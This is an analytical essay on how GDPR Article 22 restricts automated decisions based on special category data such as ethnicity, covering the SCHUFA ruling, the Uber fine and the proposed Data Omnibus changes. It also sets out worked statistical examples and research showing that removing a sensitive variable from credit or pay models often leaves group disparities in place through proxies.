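Regulators enforce the article. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros for making unlawful automated decisions and giving drivers too little information, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation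 followed complaints from 171 French drivers and that Uber said it would appeal. The violation did not depend on special category data, because paragraph 1 protects people from unreviewed decisions whatever data go into them.

### When a score is already the decision

*SCHUFA* began when a bank or similar company refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner took no action, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

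SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated OQ's score and that the lender had made the decision. On that view, nobody would have owed OQ a proper explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

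The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Many lenders consider other information too but automatically refuse anyone whose score is below a threshold, which makes it hard to say where the decision is taken (Verfassungsblog, 2023). *SCHUFA* fits well when an applicant falls below the threshold, because the score determines the outcome. But if an applicant scores just above it and the file then goes to an employee, the score may be one of several considerations.

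The distinction between calculating a score and refusing an application doesn't help a lender that builds its own software, because the lender does both. If a lender buys scores, its supplier may also be subject to Article 22. The supplier would then need to know whether its scores are based on special category data, even if it never meets an applicant.

### The three gateways and their safeguards

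Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents.

The lender would most naturally rely on the contract, but it would have difficulty showing that an automated decision is "necessary", because banks granted loans for centuries without software. Under WP251, an automated decision is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. A lender that receives 50,000 online applications a month has a better case for necessity than one that receives 50.

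A law can also authorise the decision, but it must contain suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests. In *SCHUFA*, the possible legal basis was paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. It allowed the use of a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data behind it were relevant, and if those data were not exclusively addresses. The person also had to be notified before address data were used. So German legislators had already seen a risk in scoring people by where they live, but they restricted the practice rather than banning it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the paragraph was a valid basis, because it regulated only the use of scores, not their creation.

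Where a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires suitable safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards come after the computer has decided, and they help only people who use them. An applicant can ask for a human to look again, but she probably won't unless she suspects that something like her neighbourhood counted against her.

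The GDPR's information rules help a little with this. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any trade secrecy claim to the competent authority or court instead of simply refusing to answer, as Rijo reports. The Court also suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough. The applicant might therefore learn that she would have got the loan with another postcode. She would not learn whether the lender refuses her ethnic group more often than others, because the explanation would cover only her own decision and that pattern can only be seen across thousands.

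### Paragraph 4 leaves two of the ten exceptions

Whichever exception a controller relies on to make an automated decision, Article 22(4) allows the decision to be based on special category data only with explicit consent or under a law on substantial public interest. Both grounds also require suitable safeguards.

The other eight exceptions in Article 9(2) do not allow fully automated decisions based on sensitive data. If a loan applicant has written publicly about her chronic illness, the lender might be able to record the illness under the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, provided it also has a legal basis under Article 6. But that exception would not allow the lender's software alone to refuse her a loan because of the illness. Similarly, a hospital may process diagnoses under the health care exception, but that exception does not allow software alone to refuse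 someone treatment because of a diagnosis.

The contract gateway is not enough either. To use ethnicity as an input, the lender would need a legal basis under Article 6, an Article 9 exception, a gateway under Article 22(2) and one of the two grounds in Article 22(4). Explicit consent could meet all four requirements, provided the applicant agreed freely and specifically to the use of her ethnicity in an automated decision. Consent to an automated decision in general would not meet them.

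Premise 1 is therefore accurate for solely automated decisions, and the rule is stricter than developers who know only Article 9 might expect.

### Three readings of "based on"

Under an input reading of "based on", a decision is based on ethnicity data if the system receives the data when it scores the applicant. A training reading also covers systems that used such data only during development. Under an influence reading, a decision is based on ethnicity data if ethnicity affects the result, including through proxies, even if no one recorded it.

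The input reading is the easiest to apply. Suppose the lender's form asks for ethnicity and the software uses the answer to calculate the score. A refusal is then based on special category data, and the lender needs explicit consent or a suitable law. If ethnicity carries very little weight, the lender might argue that the refusal was based on debts. The argument is weak, because Article 22(4) omits the word "solely", which appears in paragraph 1, and does not require the data to be the only or main basis.

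Suppose that 40,000 past borrowers told the lender their ethnicity and explicitly consented to its use in developing the software. The developer uses their answers during training to reduce a gap in refusal rates. New applicants never state their ethnicity, and the finished software has no field for it. Under the training reading, every new score is still in a sense based on the borrowers' answers, because the software's weights would be different without them. Article 22(4) does not specify whether the sensitive data must belong to the person being scored.

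Even so, reading "based on" to include training data fits the rest of Article 22 badly. The article protects the person who receives the decision, and the GDPR defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate the person they relate to. The consent exception also fits this reading badly. If past borrowers' data counted, their consent would presumably lift the prohibition, leaving the new applicant no say in a rule meant to protect her. The better view is that training on special category data requires an exception under Article 9 but does not make each later decision "based on" those data.

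The influence reading matters most for whether leaving sensitive data out of an algorithm satisfies the GDPR's limits. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income, employment and debts, and the lender has never asked anyone about ethnicity. One applicant lives in a postcode where 60% of residents belong to an ethnic minority, and scores 620. The other lives in a different postcode and scores 655. The lender refuses the first applicant because its cutoff is 640. On this reading, the refusal may be based on ethnicity, with the postcode acting as a proxy for it.

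The meaning of "influence" is unclear here. Past borrowers from the poorer-scoring postcode may often have defaulted because a large local factory had closed, or because the lender's staff used to charge minority customers higher interest. The software would learn the same weight from either history. If any correlation with ethnicity is enough, lenders would need applicants' explicit consent for almost every credit model in Europe. If the influence has to come from ethnicity itself, the lender would have to work out why people defaulted years ago. Under either reading, the lender would need data on ethnicity to find out whether the rule applied to it.

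### Which reading has the most support

The wording favours the input reading as a starting point. Article 22(4) refers to decisions based on special categories of personal *data*, and a trait that no one has recorded or could deduce is not data. The legislators also mentioned "discriminatory effects" in recital 71, so they could have used that phrase in Article 22(4), but they did not.

But the CJEU defines special category data broadly, which weakens the protection the input reading gives the lender. If an applicant's inputs together can reveal ethnic origin, they are special category data, and a decision that uses them is based on special category data even on the input reading. The lender would then break the rule even without an ethnicity field, and nobody would need to prove that ethnicity influenced the decision. The second half of premise 2 therefore depends partly on how much a postcode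 reveals, which is unsettled.

The two readings still give different results in some cases. Suppose the software adds up monthly spending from bank statements. One line is a trade union fee, which reveals membership, but the software treats it like a payment for groceries. Under the input reading, combined with the Court's definition, the decision could count as based on trade union data, which seems excessive. Under the influence reading it would not, because the same sum spent on groceries would have produced the same score. The reverse can happen when a set of weak proxies lowers the average score of an ethnic group, but the Court would not regard them as revealing anything about an individual applicant.

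WP251 supports a position between the input and influence readings. The Working Party wrote that profiling can create special category data by inferring, for example, a person's health from their food shopping, and that controllers must treat such inferences as special category data. If the lender's software first estimated ethnicity and then used the estimate, the decision would be based on special category data. But the guidelines do not apply Article 22(4) to every unnoticed correlation. The Working Party addressed such correlations mainly through safeguards, and recommended that controllers regularly check their datasets for bias and audit their algorithms.

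Goodman and Flaxman object that the minimal interpretation would make the protection ineffective, which is an argument for something like the influence reading. They also saw a difficulty with their wider alternative, since it may be impossible to identify in advance every variable in a large enough dataset that correlates with a sensitive trait.

In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU mentioned Article 22(4) only to note that automated decisions may be based on special category data in certain specific cases. But it rejected a narrow reading of "decision" because that reading would have let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the scoring from the refusal. A lender could circumvent Article 22(4) just as easily by replacing its ethnicity field with a neighbourhood code designed to track ethnicity, so the Court would very probably treat a decision based on that code as one based on special category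 data. *SCHUFA* does not settle the much harder case of an ordinary postcode that the lender collected to send letters.

### What recital 71 asks controllers to check

Recital 71 focuses less on inputs. It says controllers should prevent discriminatory effects, correct factors that make data inaccurate, and minimise the risk of errors. Its list of traits omits sex and age, although the words "inter alia" leave room for other kinds of discriminatory effect.

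A list of inputs cannot show whether a controller has done this. Suppose the lender approves a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, to see how they repay. It finds that the software would have wrongly refused 10% of the reliable payers in the ethnic majority and 25% of those in the minority. The list of inputs would not have revealed this difference. To calculate the two percentages, the lender has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnic group, which is information it should not need if the exclusion argument is right.

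A recital does not bind anyone on its own, but the CJEU has given recital 71 some force through Article 22. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. In *SCHUFA*, the Court held that, in the light of recital 71, these measures "must include" a duty on the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Strictly, this applies only to decisions that a law authorises. However, paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 22 also use the phrase "suitable measures", and it would be odd if it required less of a lender relying on its own contract than of one relying on a statute.

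### Fairness as a binding rule

The reply also leaves out Article 5(1)(a), which requires controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". As an article, it is legally binding. It applies to all personal data, including sex and age as well as ethnicity, and to every kind of processing, including scoring that an employee later reviews. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that member states cannot authorise profiling that does not comply with Article 5(1)(a).

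The GDPR does not define "fairly". A lender could argue that it means dealing honestly with people and not using their data in ways they would not expect, and that it has nothing to do with equal results. Other language versions, which are equally authoritative, lend this reading some support. The German text uses *nach Treu und Glauben*, meaning in good faith, and the French uses *loyale*. A lender that tells applicants it uses their postcode, and then uses it as described, has arguably acted in good faith even if one ethnic group does worse.

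This is too narrow for profiling, because recital 71 introduces its list of measures with the words "in order to ensure fair and transparent processing", so it explains a duty that an article already contains. In its guidelines on data protection by design, the EDPB also lists non-discrimination as an element of fairness and tells controllers to adjust their algorithms when they uncover biases. The Dutch data protection authority has fined the country's tax administration for discriminatory processing, which the authority considered unfair.

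Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. If fairness includes preventing discriminatory effects, a list of inputs is weak evidence of it, so a lender has good reason to measure its results too. But the GDPR does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and the CJEU has not held that a difference in refusal rates makes processing unfair by itself.

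### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's proposal, the Data Omnibus would turn Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed. It would also let a controller rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision, which would remove the lender's main difficulty in using that exception. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded that such decisions should remain prohibited in principle.

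The member states have changed their position at least once. The Council's first compromise draft dropped the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. A version was back by 22 June. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) appears to restore the language of a right. Its recital 38 keeps the Commission's point that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

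That was a draft, and the member states kept negotiating until their ambassadors agreed a mandate on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position, and that its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects that position in February 2027. The current Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text and that text takes effect.

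The UK has replaced its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, according to Rijo, it has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve special category data. Whether a British lender's postcodes count as ethnicity data therefore matters even more, because the answer now determines whether the stricter rule applies. In the EU, the Commission's proposal did not change the paragraph on special category data, and the Council's June draft only renumbered it as paragraph 3. Both kept the words "based on" without defining them.

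## What removing a sensitive variable does to a model

Premise 3 of the exclusion argument is that a decision not based on a trait does not discriminate on it. Equality law has its own rules on that, but most people who leave out a sensitive variable also expect the model to treat groups more equally. They expect this of a model without ethnicity, for example, compared with a model that includes it. In practice, removing the variable sometimes narrows the gap between groups, often changes very little and occasionally widens it. The result depends mainly on why one group did worse in the training data and how well the remaining inputs predict who belongs to that group.

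### How the missing effect moves into other inputs

Training a model means finding the combination of inputs that best fits past results. If the inputs leave out a factor that influenced those results, training attributes part of that factor's effect to any inputs correlated with it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, applies it to discrimination with a simple model of pay.

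Suppose that past pay *y* depended on years of education *x* and on whether a person belonged to a minority, *s*, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

y = a + b·x + c·s + random noise

A developer leaves out *s* and fits a straight line to pay and education alone. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of *x* and *y* (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of *x* (how widely it is spread). Because *y* contains both b·x and c·s, its covariance with *x* is b·var(x) + c·cov(x,s). Dividing by var(x) gives:

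slope = b + c · cov(x,s) / var(x)

The correct slope is *b*, and the rest is bias. The bias is zero only if belonging to the minority made no difference to past pay, or if both groups have the same average education. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the bias.

In an invented example, an employer used to pay workers 1,000 euros a month, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 if they belonged to a minority. The majority and minority groups are the same size. Half of the majority workers have 10 years of education and half have 14, while half of the minority workers have 8 years and half have 12. Average pay is 2,200 euros in the majority and 1,500 in the minority. Education explains 200 euros of the 700-euro gap, and the penalty explains the other 500.

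The employer now trains a model to propose salaries without using ethnicity. The variance of education is 5 and its covariance with minority membership is −0.5, so the slope is 100 + (−500 × −0.5 / 5) = 150. The line must pass through the overall average of 11 years of education and 1,850 euros, so the intercept is 200. The last column of the table shows an alternative, in which the developer fits the model with ethnicity and then gives everyone the same value for it.

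| Worker | Past pay | Model without ethnicity | Fitted with ethnicity, then the same value for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 10 years | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,750 |
| Majority, 14 years | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,150 |
| Minority, 8 years | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,550 |
| Minority, 12 years | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| Gap between group averages | 700 | 300 | 200 |

Leaving ethnicity out cuts the gap from 700 to 300. Education accounts for only 200 of the remaining 300 under the employer's own pay rule. The other 100 is a fifth of the old penalty, which the model now applies through education by valuing each year at 150 euros instead of 100. This disadvantages everyone with little education, including the majority worker with 10 years, who gets 1,700 instead of 1,750. The minority worker with 12 years gains 50, but the minority still loses on average because its members tend to have less education.

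Žliobaitė's own example uses the same pay rule with ten people and different years of education. Her model without ethnicity is 602 + 128 × education, and she concludes that removing a sensitive variable is likely to "amplify discrimination". But the average gap was 760 in her data on past pay and is about 333 in the model's predictions. Education explains only 260, so removing ethnicity left some of the discrimination in place but did not amplify it relative to past pay.

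### How much of the penalty survives

In a linear regression, the share of the penalty that remains after removing the sensitive variable equals the share of the variation in group membership that the other inputs explain (R²). In the pay example, education explains 20% of the variation in minority membership, so 100 euros of the 500-euro penalty remain.

Now suppose the employer adds postcode and a dozen other fields. None of them affected past pay, but together with education they explain 80% of the variation in ethnicity. Then 400 of the 500 euros remain, and the predicted gap is 600, although the model has no ethnicity field. If the inputs identified every minority member, excluding ethnicity would change nothing. More flexible models do not follow this formula exactly, but they can often recover more of the missing variable because they can combine inputs in ways that a linear model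 cannot.

Exclusion therefore works best with a few inputs that are only weakly related to the trait. Ruf and Detyniecki accept that it can work for conventional software with a manageable amount of data, but object to it for AI systems, whose decisions may rest on hundreds or thousands of correlated attributes. That is reasonable in general, but the number of inputs is only a rough guide, because in a segregated city a detailed address alone can indicate the trait. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) cites Amazon's free same-day delivery as a prominent case in which omitting the sensitive attribute did not work. Amazon said it had used no data on race to decide where to offer the service.

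### Training with the variable and then neutralising it

The last column of the table shows the procedure Žliobaitė recommends. The developer first fits the model with ethnicity included, which recovers the true pay rule, with 100 euros for each year of education and a penalty of 500. The developer then replaces the ethnicity term with a constant. The finished model can score people without data on their ethnicity, but the developer needs such data to train it, and whether the law permits that use is a separate question.

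The constant determines who bears the cost of removing the penalty. If the model treats everyone as part of the majority, average pay rises from 1,850 to 2,100 euros. If it treats everyone as part of the minority, average pay falls to 1,600. Žliobaitė suggests using the average value of the sensitive variable, which is 0.5 here and leaves total pay unchanged. The gap between the groups is 200 euros whichever constant the developer chooses.

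Keeping ethnicity as an ordinary input would be worse than leaving it out, because the model would reproduce the whole 700-euro gap and offer a minority worker 500 euros less than a majority worker with the same education. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) calls this explicit discrimination, as opposed to the latent discrimination that enters through correlated inputs when the variable is missing.

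Žliobaitė's procedure also has limits. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that using a trait in training but not in prediction does not prevent unequal results if other inputs partly predict the trait. In the pay example, 200 euros of the gap remain, and anyone who thinks the minority has less education because its schools were worse may object to that part too. When ethnicity changes the effect of other inputs, the choice of constant shifts different people's predictions by different amounts, and no choice is obviously neutral.

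### Removing gender from census data

In their experiment on predicting incomes above $50,000 from American census records, Besse and colleagues measured inequality with the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable decision | other group)

If the lender approves 45% of minority applicants and 60% of majority applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Researchers often use 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value, a convention that Besse and colleagues trace to a Californian employment commission in 1971. Estimates of the ratio can be quite uncertain. When Besse and colleagues compared applicants by origin in a German credit dataset, they calculated a ratio of 0.77 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8.

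In the census records, the ratio was 0.36 for women relative to men and 0.60 for non-white people relative to white people. Besse and colleagues then trained four kinds of model, including logistic regression and a neural network. All four predicted high incomes for women even less often, relative to men, than the records showed. The models tended to miss high earners, especially women. Training on equal numbers of men and women gave much the same result.

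They then removed gender and retrained three of the models. The ratio and the accuracy both stayed "almost unchanged". They had already deleted a redundant field that recorded whether someone was a husband or a wife, so the most obvious substitute for gender was gone, but marital status, occupation and weekly working hours remained.

Besse and colleagues conclude that the models reconstructed gender from the other variables. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. In a linear model, removing the variable changes the predicted gap by c × (1 − R²). This change is small if the other inputs predict gender well (R² near 1), or if gender made little difference once occupation, hours and marital status were known (c near 0). In the second case there is nothing to reconstruct, and Žliobaitė's procedure would not change the gap either. In both cases, deleting the gender column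 does not produce equal results.

Besse and colleagues also tried a method that French courts have accepted as evidence of discrimination since 2006. It compares the decision about a person with the decision about an invented person who differs only in gender. A model without a gender field always passes, because the two people have the same inputs. The researchers also built a model that did use gender but gave each person the better of the two predictions. It passed by design, but the disparate impact ratio barely changed. The lender's assurance that two applicants with the same form get the same score can therefore be true even when the ratio is very low.

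Using gender deliberately did change the results. Separate models for men and women raised the ratio in every case, but moved it only slightly closer to its level in the real incomes. A lower threshold for women brought the ratio to about 0.8, but it moderately reduced accuracy and clearly increased the number of women wrongly predicted to have high incomes. Such errors matter because wrongly approved loans can harm both the lender and the borrower.

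### When exclusion does narrow the gap

The census experiment has become a standard argument against exclusion, but it uses one dataset from 1994. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) removed the sensitive attribute in four public policy settings, with mixed results:

- In models for education crowdfunding, removal made the results somewhat fairer.
- In models of student outcomes, removal also made the results fairer, but a moderately smaller share of the top-ranked cases were correct.
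- In models for the mental health of inmates, removing race made the results somewhat less fair on average.
- In models for housing safety, removal affected neither fairness nor accuracy.

Excluding the variable thus reduced the disparity in two of the four settings but did not eliminate it in either. It did not work reliably enough to be a guarantee, though it did better than critics of exclusion sometimes suggest.

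The pay example shows that exclusion is likely to help when the past results include a penalty the developer does not want to repeat and the other inputs are weak predictors of group membership. Much of the disagreement about exclusion comes from comparing it with different alternatives. The model without ethnicity is much fairer to the minority than one that uses ethnicity like any other input (a gap of 300 instead of 700), but somewhat less fair than one built with Žliobaitė's procedure (300 instead of 200). A developer who has neither the data nor the skill for her procedure is right to prefer exclusion to ordinary inclusion in a case like this.

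It is hard to tell whether a particular case is like this, because the lender can't estimate the penalty, or how well the other inputs predict ethnicity, without knowing the ethnicity of at least some past applicants.

### When the groups differ in what the model predicts

In the pay example, the effect of ethnicity was an injustice in the training data. Other models predict a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid. If groups differ in that outcome even among people with the same recorded inputs, a model without the sensitive variable makes systematic errors about at least one group.

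*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found this in an audit of a large American online lending platform. The platform approves and prices loans automatically, and leaves out race and gender because US law forbids their use. The researchers had repayment records for 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and all the variables in the platform's risk model. Since the platform is not allowed to ask borrowers about race or gender, it had estimated race from surname and location, and gender from first names.

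The audit compared the profitability of loans to different groups. If a lender judges risk correctly and prices loans accordingly, the return should be about the same for each group. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for their actual risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%.

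The platform would not disclose its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. This model slightly overestimated women's risk of default and considerably underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's interest rates fit the same pattern, since at any given rate women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white ones. The researchers also checked whether the platform had deliberately accepted lower returns from safer groups, and whether some groups had shopped around more for good offers. Neither explained the differences in profit.

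They then trained a second model that included race and gender, and its risk estimates matched actual default rates for all groups. Overall, the two models were almost equally good at distinguishing borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model without race and gender scored 0.665 and the model with them scored 0.667. A developer who looked only at this measure would have found almost no reason to include the variables, even though the first model made systematic errors about women and Black borrowers.

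With the second model, approvals would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. Leaving out race and gender had therefore made loans too expensive for women and relatively cheap for Black borrowers. Someone who wants prices to match risk would correct both errors, but anyone who mainly wants more Black applicants to get loans has a good reason to keep race out of this model. The audit is strong evidence that excluding these traits affects what each group pays, but it doesn't show that disadvantaged groups generally gain when a model includes their traits.

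Women seem to be the clearest example of a group that can gain when a model includes a sensitive variable. Tolan reports that in COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending, women reoffend less often than men with the same score. Taking gender into account would therefore lower women's scores. Judges who rely on the unadjusted score may treat some women more strictly than their risk justifies.

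*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, by Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and two co-authors, uses a large public dataset from a global online lender to simulate three legal regimes. The first allowed lenders to collect gender and use it in their models, the second allowed them to collect it but not to use it as an input, and the third banned both. Ovchinnikov's (2022) summary of the study, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, reports significantly more discrimination and slightly lower profits where the law banned the use of gender. Machine learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical ones under all three regimes.

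Including race can also improve predictions for the group that excluding it is supposed to protect. Using an example from college admissions, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) found in *Algorithmic Fairness* that including race could increase both equity and efficiency. Suppose that minority applicants with a test score of 600 do as well at college as majority applicants with 640, because fewer of them could afford coaching for the test. A model without race ranks everyone by test score. Adding race moves the minority applicants up, so the college admits more of them and its students get better grades.

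If the error ran the other way, including race would lower the minority's predicted grades, as it raised Black borrowers' estimated risk in the lending audit. Kleinberg and colleagues would still use the most accurate prediction. They think a preference for fairness should change how a college uses the prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not how it calculates it. This approach is attractive because it separates the factual question from the moral one, but it requires the college to know each applicant's race when it decides. In the EU, Article 22(4) would restrict a lender that did the same with ethnicity in a solely automated decision.

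Including a sensitive variable can also make a model fairer when the relationship between inputs and outcome varies between groups, as *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* points out. Suppose that 15% of men with a gap in their employment history default on a loan, usually after losing a job, but only 7% of women with such a gap do, because many of them were on parental leave. If 80% of past borrowers with a gap were men, a model without gender predicts a default rate of 13.4% for everyone with a gap. A lender that refuses anyone above 10% would then turn down women with a gap, even though their default rate is below its limit.

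### Traits in free text

The examples so far have used forms with separate fields, where a developer can see what is being removed. But much of the information employers and lenders now give AI systems is text. Ruf and Detyniecki describe how a CV can reveal gender even after someone has deleted the gender field. Some hobbies are more common among women or men. In languages with grammatical gender, a single adjective or job title can reveal the applicant's gender. In a country where only men do military service, the age at which someone started university is also a clue.

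A language model that reads the whole CV receives all these clues together. It has no gender variable that a developer could drop, and an instruction to ignore gender leaves the clues in the text. In terms of the pay example, the R² for gender may be close to 1 for a detailed CV in French or Polish, in which case exclusion in the ordinary sense achieves almost nothing. A high R² doesn't show how far the clues affect a particular model's decisions, which a developer can find out only by comparing its results for women and men.

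### Groups with few past cases

A group can also do badly because the lender knows too little about its members, even if they repay as reliably as everyone else. Goodman and Flaxman call this "uncertainty bias". It arises when a group is underrepresented in the data and a cautious decision rule favours people whose risk can be estimated more precisely.

One demonstration used simulated datasets of 500 borrowers. Every borrower had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race, and only the share of non-white borrowers varied. The lender used logistic regression to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, and approved a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than about 30% of the data.

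The 30% comes from a calculation in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying. A repayment rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.944. The approval limit of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.197. The lower end of the interval may therefore be at most 0.747 below the estimate.

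For a group of *n* people with a repayment rate of 95%, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Approval thus requires:

1.96 / √(0.0475 × n) < 0.747

The lender approves a group when the data include at least about 145 of its members, which is 29% of the 500 borrowers. The lender refuses the 100 non-white borrowers because the lower end of their interval is about 88.5%. It approves the 400 white borrowers because the lower end of theirs is about 92.4%.

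The 30% figure depends on the size of the dataset, because the result depends on the number of people in the group. In a dataset of 5,000, a minority of 3% would have 150 members and would get loans. Large lenders are therefore less likely to have this problem with large minorities, but may still have it with small ones.

Removing race would eliminate the uncertainty bias in Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, although they say that removing variables does not address it. The intervals in the simulation can differ by race only because the model has race as an input. Without it, the model would pool all 500 borrowers, the lower end of the interval would be about 92.7%, and everyone would get a loan. Their claim holds when other inputs separate the groups. If the 100 non-white borrowers were the only people in one postcode, a model with postcode but not race would produce the same wide interval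 and refuse them all. Real data are less extreme, but Goodman and Flaxman note that models combine occupation, location, spending and other details, and that rare combinations have very few past cases. Members of a small minority are likely to have such combinations more often.

The problem can also sustain itself, because a lender learns about repayment only from the loans it makes. A group it refuses adds no repayment records, so the well-represented group makes up a growing share of the data. Removing more variables would not produce the missing records. The lender could get them by approving some applicants whose estimated risk is acceptable but uncertain, and recording whether they repay.

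## Removing the correlated variables as well

If a model can reconstruct ethnicity from postcode and income, the obvious repair is to remove postcode and income too. Lenders in the United States already do something like this. Coots and colleagues report that automated lending models there leave out proxies for race and gender as well as the traits themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes removal as what usually happens once a reviewer has identified a variable as a proxy. (Sharma works at the online lender Upstart.)

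Removing the correlated variables as well would make the exclusion argument much more plausible. The argument's second premise would then be that a model without the sensitive variable or any proxy for it does not base decisions on the trait. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a proxy and finding the proxies.

### The dilemma

Goodman and Flaxman described two possible readings of the GDPR's rules on profiling with sensitive data. They thought the minimal reading, which covers only explicitly sensitive variables, would be ineffective. The maximal reading would also require the controller to keep every correlated variable out of the algorithm, which they thought was infeasible.

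The CJEU has since settled somewhere between the two, but the claim that thorough removal is infeasible still matters to any developer who wants to try it. It rests on three premises:

1. Variables that correlate with a sensitive trait also carry legitimate information, which the model would lose.
2. Variables that look harmless can predict a trait, especially in combination.
3. In a large dataset, nobody can list all the proxies in advance.

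Goodman and Flaxman conclude that removing everything correlated with a sensitive trait could leave a predictor "virtually useless".

### Whether a proxy carries information of its own

Goodman and Flaxman quote Calders and Verwer, who wrote that a postcode can reveal race and still give "useful, non-discriminatory information on loan defaulting". Žliobaitė (2015), in *digital redlining*, gives an example with income. She invented a bank whose analysts had rated younger clients and clients with low incomes as riskier. When she fitted a model with both variables, each unit of income lowered the risk score by 0.080. When she left age out, the figure rose to 0.087, because older clients also tended to earn more. Deleting income as well would remove both the extra 0.007 that came from age and the 0.080 that had nothing to do with age.

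Postcodes are more doubtful. Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, built a model of loan default from 98,698 Brazilian records. It used ten variables, including age, payment habits and the first three digits of the postcode, but not race. They calculated how far each person's postcode raised or lowered the predicted risk and averaged the results by area. These averages had a correlation of 0.83 with the non-white share of each area's population in the census. When they gave people from São Paulo state a postcode in Bahia, which has a much larger non-white population, and changed nothing else, the credit score fell in 99.8% of cases.

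They then replaced the postcode with the non-white share of the area's population and retrained the model. Its accuracy and error rates barely changed. If the postcode had carried much useful information apart from racial composition, the replacement should have made the model worse. So for this model, Calders and Verwer's claim looks wrong.

The experiment does not show that the information was illegitimate, though. Racial composition may be a proxy for local unemployment or poverty, and Vilarino and Vicente accept that the match could have other causes. Three digits of a postcode also cover a large area, and a full postcode might reflect local facts, such as a factory closure, that three digits miss.

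### Combinations and the length of the list

Variables that are individually uncorrelated with ethnicity can still reveal it in combination. As an extreme hypothetical, suppose half of each ethnic group rents and half of each group lives in the city centre. Minority applicants either rent in the centre or own a home outside it, while majority applicants either own in the centre or rent outside it. Together, the two variables identify every applicant's group, but someone checking them one at a time would find no correlation and remove neither.

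How well the other variables predict a sensitive trait varies widely between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a trait from all the other variables together, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.68 for ethnicity in American census data on employment, 0.93 for gender in census data on income, and 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays, which have no column that a developer could delete. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model could still reconstruct gender after all demographic variables were removed. The most influential remaining variables included credit limit and repayment history, which a lender would be unlikely to give up.

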